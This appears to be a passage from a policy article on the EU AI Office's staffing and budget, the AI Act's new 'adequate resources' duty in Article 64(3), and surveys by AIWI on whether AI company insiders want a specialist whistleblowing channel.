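Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the AI Office's staffing since before the rules on models applied. In early 2025 he wrote that the office had about 85 staff, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that work and pointed out that the UK's AI safety institute had over 150 staff for advanced AI alone.

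Money was part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the British institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the institute in 2025. Losing two people could be serious, because a team of 30 or 40 may have only two who know how to check a particular kind of test.

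The criticism grew after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. In remarks that Uuk summarised in October, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, so his criticism was not routine opposition. The New York Times article in the same newsletter reported that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement and that the AI Office was still building its technical know-how.

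In September eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders, a Czech site for people who start AI companies, concluded that with so few staff, the main short-term risk for its readers is a complaint rather than an audit started by officials. If that's right, a small team makes whistleblowers more important, because their reports help decide what it investigates. It also makes each report harder to check.

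The open letter that The Future Society and others published in November was less concerned with headcount. According to Uuk, it called for the EU to be able to verify claims, including those about how much computing power companies use and what their evaluations found. The engineer's case depends on this ability, because a hundred more lawyers would not help much if none of them could understand the transcripts.

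Virkkunen gave her figures in June in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. By then the AI Office had about 65% more staff than the 85 Voss had counted. In November 2025 it had planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. In the autumn of 2026 Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

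There is also some evidence that the AI Office's existing staff can ask good questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who founded a compliance firm, wrote that the Office's first "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested. However, staff who can ask demanding questions may not be able to judge the answers, which is harder.

In July, Parliament and the member states added Article 64(3) to the AI Act, which legally requires that the AI Office be allocated "adequate resources" to do its work and use its powers. In the amending law's recitals, they mention "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise" and expect the AI Office to act within reasonable timeframes.

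The duty is weaker than it sounds because it contains no number and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the people who set the EU's budget can still decide how much is adequate. But critics in Parliament can cite the duty when they negotiate that budget. The emphasis on permanent staff is sensible, because learning to judge these tests takes time and officials who leave take their knowledge with them.

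The amendments also let the AI Office recover the full cost of a case, including staff and technical resources, from a company whose AI system broke the rules. This could make an expensive investigation of the Munich image generator easier to justify. But the AI Office has to hire the specialists before it can prove a breach, and the provision does not cover cases about models, such as the engineer's.

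### Do insiders want a specialist?

AIWI concluded from its 2025 survey that people at leading AI companies "urgently need a specialized channel". In the two anonymous answers it published, the respondents welcomed a dedicated channel. Neither mentioned the technical knowledge of the people who would receive reports, so both could have been just as happy with an AI channel staffed entirely by lawyers.

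AIWI argues that insiders benefit from a recipient who can assess their concern, because even they find it hard to tell whether they should be worried. This is convincing in the engineer's case, since she knows her own test but may not know whether a gap of nine to three is alarming. However, the claim is AIWI's argument, not a survey result. AIWI also did not explain in its announcement how it found the survey's respondents.

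A newer survey could provide better evidence. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. The core survey takes five minutes and an extended part takes ten. AIWI plans to publish a report.

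The survey has to balance anonymity against proof that respondents work at these companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI relies on how it recruits people and on questions that only an insider could easily answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect fake responses. A cautious engineer might notice the contradiction and decide not to take part.

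People with strong views about whistleblowing are probably more likely to answer the survey, so a large majority in favour of a specialist recipient would not show that most employees want one. The survey also leaves out Mistral and every other developer based in the EU, although the Whistleblower Directive protects their staff most clearly.
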